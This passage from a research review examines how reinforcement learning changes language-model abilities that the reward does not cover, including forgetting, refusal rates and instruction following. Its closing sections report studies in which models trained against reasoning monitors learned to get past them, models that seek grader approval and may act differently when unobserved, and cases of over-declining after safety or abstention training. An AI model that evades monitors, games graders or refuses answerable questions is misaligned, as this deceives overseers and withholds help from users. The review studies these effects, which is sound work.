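|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 72.8 | 5.7 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 15.3 |
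| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 32.7 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 85.9 | 43.2 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 83.6 | 73.7 |

Before any training, the model solved 20.8% of the route-finding problems when it reasoned before answering. GRPO raised this to 46.1%, but after training on the next task, geometry, it fell to 11.0%. The model also lost some of the abilities it had before the training. Its average on eleven general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT, although the GRPO model improved on some maths tests.

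So SFT still forgot about twice as much as GRPO. This comparison is less sound than the comparisons within reinforcement learning, because the SFT model learned to give only the answer while the reinforcement learning models learned to reason first. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can cause serious forgetting, but weaker evidence of how much more SFT forgets.

It is also unclear how much of the forgetting came from unfamiliar tasks, because Luo and colleagues used a newer model than Lai and colleagues, five times the learning rate for reinforcement learning, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The MRCL scores mostly measure skills that the model learned during the same sequence of training. These skills may be more fragile than the long-standing abilities that *RL's Razor* tested.

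CPO, short for continual policy optimisation, tries to protect the weights that earlier tasks relied on. After each task it finds the weights that moved most, 2.5% of each weight matrix in the 4-billion-parameter model, and adds them to a protected set $P$. During the next task it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$
\frac{\lambda}{|P|}\sum_{k \in P} |\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k|
$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the current value of a protected weight, $\tilde\theta_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The method stores no old data. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final average of 56.2, hardly better than GSPO alone, so the choice of weights matters. The gain was smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model, where CPO finished at 53.8 and GSPO at 49.9. During the first task the protected set is empty, so the penalty does not preserve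 what the model learned in pretraining.

Training on a single task can also cause this kind of damage. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained Qwen3-VL models, each on a single MRCL task. After GRPO on medical images, the 2-billion-parameter model answered 99.8% of the medical questions correctly, but its score on counting objects in pictures had fallen by 67% of its original value. Its reasoning was still fluent but no longer matched the picture, and sometimes described objects that weren't there.

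Averages over ten benchmarks hid such losses, because scores on science and reasoning often rose in the same runs. The earlier studies mostly reported averages over old tasks, so a flat average doesn't rule out a large loss on one task. Picking the worst of ten benchmarks exaggerates forgetting somewhat, because the lowest score is partly chance, but chance can't explain a fall of 67%. SFT on the same medical task did only slightly worse, with a fall of 79% on its worst benchmark.

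In Kumar and colleagues' version of the digit experiment, GRPO on digit parity lowered the network's accuracy on clothes from 88.7% to 16.7%. Their network had learned only the clothes task before fine-tuning, whereas the one in *RL's Razor* had learned both tasks. This may explain the drop, because a network that has never seen the new task has no correct behaviour close to its current behaviour to reinforce. This explanation would also fit the simulation in which reinforcement learning caused more forgetting when its target was far away.

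Kumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in four text-only models than in models that read images. This helps reconcile the two sides, since *RL's Razor* and Chen and colleagues tested language models on text, mostly on tasks the models could already partly do.

### Why a KL penalty is not a guarantee

Penalising KL divergence on the new task may not prevent forgetting, even though that divergence predicts it. The forgetting law comes from runs that mostly had no such penalty, and two policies with the same divergence on the trained prompts can differ greatly in how much they forget, as the earlier two-prompt example showed.

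The law is also weaker outside the experiments that produced it. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues checked, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Training on different tasks can evidently produce similar divergences but very different amounts of forgetting. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while SFT on IFEval produced a divergence of 61.1 and performance on other tasks fell by 26.2 points.

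The oracle experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the team chose the labels and then saw forgetting fall. But the experiment changed which answers the network learned, whereas an ordinary KL penalty leaves the reward as it is and makes the policy give up some of it to stay closer to the original model.

Luo and colleagues prove what kind of divergence would give a guarantee. If $B$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same old-task prompt and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, then

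$$
\text{loss on the old task} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}
$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. The usual penalty is computed on the new task's prompts and puts no limit on $D_{\text{old}}$. Even the right divergence has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, ruling out a loss of more than ten points requires a $D_{\text{old}}$ of at most 0.0001.

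In practice the penalty sometimes helps. Luo and colleagues' results are more favourable to it than their conclusion, which is that it fails to prevent forgetting and limits learning. With the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points on average instead of 10.9, and its final accuracy was higher. The 2-billion-parameter model also forgot less, but it learned so much less that its final accuracy was two points lower.

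The penalty's effect varied more in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. After training on medical images, it reduced the worst loss on any benchmark from 67% to 36% in the smallest Qwen model, and from 57% to 26% in InternVL3.5. In Google's Gemma 4 E2B, however, the worst loss was 13% without the penalty and 53% with it. These are mostly single runs, so the Gemma result may be partly chance, but a developer couldn't have relied on the penalty to prevent large losses in any of the three models.

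### From short runs to preference training

These experiments all used automatic checks as the reward, not a reward model for human preferences. They trained on one task, or a few in a row, usually for a few hundred steps or one or two passes through the data. InstructGPT's PPO run covered many kinds of customer requests, but its published scores can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT.

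Part of the argument should also apply to PPO against a reward model, which is on-policy too and so starts from answers the model is already likely to give. A broad set of prompts may also reduce forgetting, because it leaves fewer abilities without any training signal.

The argument about nearby solutions carries over less well to reward models, because it assumes a reward of 0 or 1. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is at a KL divergence of $-\log 0.3$, or 1.2, from the model. Once every answer in a group is right, GRPO without a KL penalty gets no further gradient from that prompt. A reward model gives nearly every answer a slightly different score, so training can almost always move the policy towards a higher-scoring answer. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. If the starting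 model wrote that answer once in a million attempts, the divergence would be 13.8.

Long preference training can therefore move a policy much farther from its starting point than the runs in *RL's Razor* did. How far depends on the penalty and on when the developers stop training. *RL's Razor* also notes that the link between KL divergence and forgetting remains untested at the scale of the largest models.

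## What do models lose when only checkable answers are rewarded?

The losses researchers have measured after training with rewards from automatic checks are mostly limited to particular skills. A model may get worse at locating objects in a picture, or stop reporting when a question has no answer, while its scores on other tests outside the reward hold steady or rise.

### Models that read images

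Phan and colleagues compared open vision-language models with versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. The six benchmarks needed little step-by-step reasoning and included tests of reading text in images, judging a photograph's aesthetics and handling distorted pictures. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters, generally scored lower than the originals on perception and robustness. The drop was most consistent on VisOnlyQA, a test of basic visual recognition.

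Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B-RL stayed close to its starting model. Its developers trained it with both automatic checks and reward models for human preferences, and Phan and colleagues suspect that this mixture is why. That is plausible, but MiMo-VL also has a different base model and different training data, and its developers haven't published how they balanced the rewards.

In a cleaner test, the team did their own training run, using about 70,000 maths and picture-reasoning problems to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps with no KL penalty. With reasoning rewards alone, the model's performance on a perception task dropped by about 7%, and had fallen below its starting point after about 100 steps. The table shows six of the team's nine tests. The last two columns are for models that also trained on general data.

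| Test | Before training | Reasoning only | General data, equal weights | General data, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (locating the object a question refers to) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 67.24 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.72 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people about their photos) | 50.82 | 62.45 | 54.05 | 61.97 |
| MMBench (general picture questions) | 71.82 | 77.84 | 75.34 | 78.52 |
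| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 25.55 | 33.87 | 31.91 | 34.15 |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 40.83 |

Reasoning-only training raised seven of the nine scores, including an 11.6-point gain on VizWiz, which is not a maths test. The clear loss was on LISA, where the model has to point at something instead of explaining it.

Some of the differences between models may come from how they format their answers. Vision-R1-7B, one of the open reasoning models, scored zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, where guessing would have scored above zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 6.2% on multiple-choice science questions before training. The automatic grader probably couldn't find an answer in the expected place, so neither score is good evidence of what the model knew.

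### RECAP

Phan and colleagues' remedy is called RECAP, short for Replay-Enhanced Capability Preservation. It mixes general data into the reasoning training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this came from a set of 321,000 examples of drawing a box around a described object, with a reward for overlap with the correct box, and 66,000 examples of reading text, which the model learned by imitation. The method draws equally from each source, then adjusts how much each objective counts:

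$$
\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\text{average loss over the previous 10 steps}}{\text{average loss over the latest 10 steps}}
$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the weight on objective $k$, $K$ is the number of objectives, $i_k$ measures how much the loss has fluctuated relative to its size, and the temperature $T$ keeps the weights from differing too much. An objective's $c$ is above 1 while it is still improving and near 1 once it has levelled off. The reward for using the required answer format levelled off within about 50 steps, so RECAP shifted weight from format to accuracy, which kept fluctuating.

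With the team's setting of $T = 5$, the shifts in weight are small. Late in training, $c$ was about 1 for both objectives, and $i$ was about 0.3 for accuracy and 0 for format, so accuracy got only 6% more weight than format. Although the method is meant to prevent forgetting, the rule can give slightly less weight to a skill that is getting worse than to one that is holding steady. For example, if the loss on an old skill rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its $c$ drops to 0.67, which lowers its weight.

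The general data therefore probably provides most of the protection, since the model kept its full LISA score even with equal weights. However, LISA was no longer an unrewarded task in that run, because the model was also rewarded for drawing boxes around described objects, which is much the same skill. Replay was less successful at preserving the ability to read text. When the team used only half as much general data as reasoning data, the OCRBench v2 score fell to 35.49, three points lower than after reasoning-only training.

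Reweighting seems to have helped reasoning more than retention. RECAP scored 4.8 points higher than equal weights on MathVerse and matched the reasoning-only model, although only about a third of its examples were reasoning problems. That is a large gain from small changes in weight, and the team does not report the spread across repeated runs. However, RECAP also beat equal weights on all six tests in a separate experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, by 0.7 to 10.6 points.

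A KL penalty added little here. Combined with equal-weight replay, it left the LISA score at 65.08 and lowered the MMMU-Pro score from 31.91 to 29.59. RECAP also shortened the model's reasoning on the training problems, from an average of 67 words to 27.

### Declining to answer

Rewarding only correct answers favours guessing over "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition maths problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

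They then tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems, 1,032 factual questions nobody can answer (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems altered to remove essential information or make it vague. One alteration replaced the whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers".

All four models declined less often on all three tests after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. It was already answering most of them, so reinforcement learning made an existing weakness worse.

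Next, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only the answer "I don't know". Each cell below gives two percentages, the first for ordinary training and the second for training with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined: word problems | Declined: factual questions | Correct: school maths (GSM8K) | Correct: competition maths (AMC 2023) |
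|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the models learned to decline far more often than they ever had, and the two instruction-tuned ones often did so within 50 steps. The smallest model needed unanswerable problems to make up 30% of its data. The habit also carried over from maths to factual questions. But the team didn't test factual questions that have answers, so a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable ones might also decline many it could answer.

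The reward partly explains the lower maths scores. Suppose the model can't tell whether a problem is answerable, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it were. When 10% of problems are unanswerable, the average reward is 0.1 for declining and $0.9p$ for answering, so declining is better rewarded whenever $p$ is below 11%. When half are unanswerable, declining is better rewarded unless the model is certain to succeed. In the runs where half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable maths fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

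Over-caution can't explain every drop. The smallest model lost ten points on the competition problems, though it hardly learned to decline. That test has only 40 problems, so ten points is four problems, and chance may account for much of the drop. Shi and Song's team also checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable questions, so training sometimes rewarded the model for giving up on a problem it could have solved.

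Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, look for a reward that avoids both extremes. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that maximising correct answers drives a model to attempt everything, while minimising false ones drives it to decline everything. Their reward depends on how the model did before training. If it was right on a share $x_0$ of questions and gave false answers on a share $y_0$, a correct answer earns $y_0$, a false one costs $x_0$, and declining an answerable question earns nothing. Answering such a question then pays only if

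$$
p\,y_0 - (1-p)\,x_0 > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}
$$

A model that started with 60% correct and 30% false answers should therefore attempt a question only if it has at least a 67% chance of being right. Gui and colleagues also check each step of the reasoning against supporting documents. Unsupported steps are rewarded less when the answer is right, and supported steps are penalized less when it is wrong. On three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the method gave false answers 4.7 points less often on average than earlier RLVR methods, and correct answers 1.6 points more often. The check requires a known list of evidence for every question, which most real conversations don't have.

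Other rewards can push a model the opposite way. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its model scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's general chat model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to reinforcement learning for safety, which made the model decline some questions. Without that stage, the model could have scored over 70%.

### Instructions about format and length

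A person who asks for a maths solution in lower case, or in under 500 words, cares about more than the final number. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 420 maths problems, each with one to three such constraints. A program checks whether the answer meets all of them, separately from whether the maths is right. The best of 23 reasoning models met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

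A low score alone doesn't show that reasoning training caused the failures, so the team trained four Qwen models in several ways on the same maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught them to imitate long solutions from another model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The last column shows results with a small extra reward for using the special markers that separate reasoning from the answer. Each figure is the percentage of problems on which the model met every constraint.

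| Starting model | Before | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

All four models got worse under plain GRPO, but only one loss was large. The number of problems on which Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint fell from 67 to 44. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 42 to 40, which could easily be chance. SFT did more damage than GRPO in three of the four models, which agrees with most comparisons of the two methods. These were base models that followed few constraints to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much a well-trained assistant would lose.

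Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the cause, because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they gave a small reasoning model further reinforcement learning with different limits on answer length, and gave no reward for answers that ran over. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which the model met all constraints rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but average maths accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. Training with a limit of 8,000 tokens instead lowered the share to 14.3% and raised accuracy to 39.8%.

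Other evidence for the length explanation is weaker. Models followed fewer constraints when their reasoning was longer, but they also reason for longer on harder problems, where they follow fewer constraints anyway. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured how much reasoning helped or hurt on each prompt in two general instruction-following tests, and found almost no correlation between this effect and the length of the reasoning (−0.07 and 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Neither result rules out the training experiment's conclusion, because that experiment changed the model and not just the length of one answer.

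Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's constraint-following score from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model was evidently able to follow many of the constraints it had previously failed to follow. The reminder also lowered the share of correct maths answers from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Fu and colleagues describe the trade-off between reasoning and obedience as inherent, but *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent model report, gives a reason to doubt this. The model was first trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, then in a stage that rewarded following instructions. After that stage, its score on IFBench, a test of precise constraints, rose by 14.0 points to 77.8, and its score on a test of long conversations rose by 24.7 points to 55.8. Reasoning barely suffered, with a graduate-level science score rising by 3.2 points and the maths score on AIME 2025 falling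 by 1.2.

The instruction stage in *Rufus-Air* worked better after reasoning training than directly after supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because a model has to think through a complicated set of constraints before it can satisfy them. If so, reasoning training can make a model worse at following instructions by default, while making it easier to train to follow them later.

A reward can also fail to cover whether a model stops after answering. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Under one version of its format rule, the model produced endless garbled text after its answer, because nothing in the rule required it to stop. The extra text had no effect on the score, so this wasn't reward exploitation in the usual sense. Requiring an explicit end to the answer solved the problem. The developers also found that answers kept getting longer during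 training, whatever the difficulty of the problem, unless something in the training controlled their length.

### Regressions in released models

Developers sometimes report weaknesses of this kind in their own finished models. The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* says R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at calling software functions, holding conversations over several turns, handling complex role-play and producing JSON, a structured data format. It gives no scores for these tasks. On the instruction-following test IFEval, R1 scored 83.3% and V3 86.1%.

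These gaps aren't direct evidence of forgetting. Both models were built from the same pretrained model, but V3 had its own post-training, and R1's reinforcement learning didn't start from V3. R1 also did much better than V3 on two tests of open-ended requests, including AlpacaEval 2.0 (87.6% against 70.0%), even though its training had centred on reasoning.

Sometimes a model improves less on tasks the reward barely covers. When training R1, DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each attempt took a long time to check. R1 beat V3 by about 30 points on a set of short coding problems but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software projects.

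General training can also erode a specialised skill. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for Alibaba's largest models. The first trained the models to imitate long reasoning. The second used reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, which raised the flagship's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. The third used SFT to teach the model to answer with or without written reasoning, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

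Scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell after the two later stages, and the Qwen team accepted the trade-off. They had tried to avoid it by including the stage-two model's own reasoning answers in the SFT data, but this did not fully prevent the fall. The results show that maths and coding can also get worse when training moves on to something else, but they don't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because one of the two later stages was supervised.

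Users can notice when a model gets worse at something that developers' benchmarks don't emphasise. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, somebody asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was more unwieldy and harder to read than GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected other things.

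Prose quality is hard to check automatically, so we would expect training that concentrates on checkable answers to cause this kind of loss. But Altman blamed priorities and didn't mention reinforcement learning. Less work on writing data, or a different pretrained model, could have caused the same loss.

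## When does training leave unrewarded tasks unharmed, or improve them?

Training on a limited reward can also make a model better at tasks the reward doesn't cover. The clearest gains have come in models with little or no earlier training as assistants, perhaps because learning to answer one kind of question helps them answer others. Model size and the choice of reward seem to matter too, but few experiments have varied only one of these factors at a time.

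### Anthropic's larger models

The best-known case is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers used RLHF on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked the models for help with any text-based task, such as answering questions or editing documents, and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies.

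The team then tested the models on seven public benchmarks. In the small models, average accuracy fell after RLHF. In the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it rose when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed about the same when it had some. The team did not mix any pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models that had already learned to write Python. The training conversations were in ordinary language, yet the models' scores on a programming test rose. The team presumes that the models had become better at following instructions in general. The evidence on summarising is weaker because the team measured only the reward model. Adding comparisons of summaries to the preference data did not make the reward model less accurate, but a policy could still get worse at writing summaries.

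### Why did InstructGPT still lose at 175 billion parameters?

Model size alone can't explain Anthropic's result, since the largest InstructGPT model lost the most points on the tests with clear losses. The choice of tests may be one reason for the difference. InstructGPT did worst on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation, all of which require the model to write its answer. Anthropic's seven tests included none of these. In five, the model chooses between options, and in another it supplies the last word of a passage. Only TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, requires a written answer, and it was the only test on which RLHF failed to improve Anthropic's large models.

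Differences between the tests can't fully explain why the results differ, because both teams used HellaSwag. Plain PPO lowered the largest GPT-3's few-shot score on it, while Anthropic's large models improved. Supervised training may have caused the drop, since OpenAI's SFT model scored even lower than its PPO model and Anthropic had no comparable stage. Anthropic had only trained its models to behave as if a long prompt of example conversations came before each request. The comparison between OpenAI's two models is loose, though, because the PPO run started from a different SFT model.

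The reward models also differed in size. OpenAI's had at most 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic's had up to 52 billion. When Bai and colleagues trained policies against one reward model and scored them with another, larger reward models were harder to exploit. Anthropic also collected preferences about harmlessness, which OpenAI did not. Nobody has rerun either experiment with only one of these factors changed, so we can't say how much each contributed.

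After RLHF, Anthropic's large models scored higher when prompts contained only a question, but their scores stayed level when prompts also included examples. This suggests that RLHF teaches a model to recognise that it should answer, which a pretrained model may not do without examples. InstructGPT's improvement on French instructions and questions about code looks similar.

Bai and colleagues expected large models to lose less because earlier research had found them less prone to forgetting, and they warned against extrapolating from small models. Newer evidence doesn't show such a clear pattern. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Whether a model's progress in maths carried over to other tasks depended more consistently on the training method than on the model's size. The models also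 differed in their data and architecture, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of size.

### A reward that suits the question

Preference training can cover many kinds of request and still reward the wrong kind of answer to some. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tested how much this matters by training the same model with PPO on several simple rewards.

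Their simplest reward was the number of words in the answer divided by 100. Their most elaborate one treated two kinds of question differently:

$$
r = \begin{cases} \text{length} \times \text{variety} \times \text{relevance} & \text{for open-ended questions} \\ \text{variety} \times \text{similarity to a reference answer} & \text{for closed questions} \end{cases}
$$

The reward for variety discourages repetition by measuring the share of three-word sequences in the answer that are distinct. A separate network scores either the answer's relevance to the question or its similarity to the reference answer. The researchers rescaled the similarity score so that answers scored either way received similar rewards.

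"How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" is a closed question, and the person asking wants a number. Under the length-based formula, a ten-word reply gets 0.1 for length and a 200-word reply gets 2, so the long reply would get 20 times as much reward if the other factors were equal. The formula for closed questions removes this incentive to write long replies.

Kim and Seo trained LLaMA-2-7B for up to 5,000 steps and judged quality with a 34-billion-parameter reward model. When the training reward was length alone, quality rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Penalising repetition made the fall smaller, and adding relevance to the reward largely prevented it. Quality improved most steadily when the reward varied with the type of question. Rewarding length on every question particularly harmed answers to closed questions.

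The researchers also tested the models for an alignment tax on Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They report that distinguishing between the two kinds of question improved preference scores with minimal tax. That makes sense if many of the tasks need short, exact answers, which a reward for length would discourage.

However, the closed-question formula also uses a reference answer, which the simpler rewards lack. Some of the benefit could come from that extra information, so a developer without reference answers might not get all of it. GPT-4 sorted the questions, and the researchers agreed with only about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

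### From maths to other tasks

Training only on maths can improve other skills, even though it covers far fewer tasks than preference training does. Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on maths problems. One copy learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The other two learned through SFT on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, one from solutions with long reasoning and the other from solutions without it.

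| Test | Before | GRPO | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
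| HaluEval (spotting made-up information) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

GRPO improved every score in the table. On the last four tests, which need little reasoning, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with GRPO, but fell to 21.1 with SFT on long reasoning and to 29.0 with SFT on shorter solutions.

Some of these changes probably come from the format of the answers. HaluEval normally asks for a yes or a no, so guessing should score about 50%, and a score of 2.3% suggests the grader couldn't find a usable answer. The pretrained model's 10.0 on CoQA also looks suspiciously low, perhaps for the same reason. Unusable answers still fail the user, but a developer could fix them more easily than lost knowledge.

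To compare models, the team calculated a "transferability index":

$$
\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on maths}}
$$

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the score before training. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the GRPO model has an index of +29.3. CoQA accounts for almost nine tenths of that, because its rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%, while the rise on MC-TACO counts as only 9%. The index can also become extreme when a model barely improves at maths, which is why SFT without long reasoning gets −250 and SFT with long reasoning gets −41, even though the model trained with long reasoning had lower scores on average. The raw scores are a better guide, and GRPO still did much better on them than either kind of SFT.

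On both kinds of task, the GRPO model's token probabilities had also moved less from the starting model's than the SFT models' had. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, which linked forgetting to KL divergence on the trained task. Huan and colleagues also measured the divergence on other tasks, which is more direct evidence about forgetting there. Changes in the network's internal activity were less informative. On tests that need little reasoning, these changes were almost as large after GRPO as after SFT with long reasoning (36.9 and 38.2 on the team's scale), yet the two models' average test scores differed by 32 points.

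The instruction-following score hardly moved in either direction on IFEval, which uses general requests. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fu and colleagues that GRPO on maths made all four of their models worse at obeying constraints on format and length. But they attached the constraints to maths problems, where a newly learned style of solution is most likely to get in the way.

Huan and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which had more to learn about answering questions of any kind than a finished assistant does. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result by rewarding traits such as truthfulness. After 100 steps of GRPO, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects outside the training data and did better on separate alignment tests. The effect was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect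 that newer models had less room for improvement and that the training data used in the experiment wasn't good enough to teach them much.

### Reasoning that is easier to monitor

Developers can read a model's written reasoning to check for unsafe intentions or shortcuts, but this works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measured how the extent to which it does so changed during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

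They added hints to questions and had a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The table shows the average change for two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on questions about science, code and general knowledge. The first column gives the change from the starting model to the best result in the first 300 steps, and the second gives the change from that peak to later results.

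| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it depended on the training data. Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates the early gains somewhat, but it can't easily explain why some data helped much more than others. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made its reasoning slightly harder to monitor on science questions and considerably harder to monitor on code.

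Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, another 600 steps on instruction-following data raised the larger model's best score from 0.542 to 0.639, and the smaller one's from 0.420 to 0.566. These runs had more training than the 800-step runs without instruction-following data, so the extra steps may have contributed, although late training on other data usually added little.

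Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability mainly to narrowing, meaning that the model settles on more predictable patterns of reasoning, and to greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers came to depend more on the written reasoning. Better reasoning doesn't explain the gains either, because task scores and monitorability sometimes moved in opposite directions. Narrowing may therefore make a model easier to supervise, even though it leaves a programmer with fewer working solutions.

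Adding monitorability to the reward can make a model's reasoning less revealing. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened because the model, trained to satisfy a monitor, learned to get past it.

### When broader training favours the wrong habit

Rewarding more kinds of task leaves fewer skills without a training signal, but it can also strengthen unwanted habits that work across those tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework in which, at a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself.

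A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy reasons about what its grader wants in a share $p$ of its answers, and those answers earn $g$ more reward on average than the rest. The rate at which expected reward rises with the log-odds of this habit is

$$
p(1-p)\,g
$$

Training therefore strengthens the habit as long as $g$ is positive. As the model learns to do the task properly, $g$ shrinks because the other answers earn more reward. If 1,000 updates all go to one kind of task, the model may soon learn it well enough to close the gap. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task that need separate skills, each skill gets only ten updates, while a habit that helps on every task gets all 1,000. Good general reasoning also gets all 1,000, so varied tasks can strengthen both the reasoning and the habit.

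*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward exploitation. A model might consider writing code that only fakes a pass on the tests, reason that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. It has then sought reward without exploiting any error. Such a model could do well on every task a broad reward covers, yet behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

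Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can produce this habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

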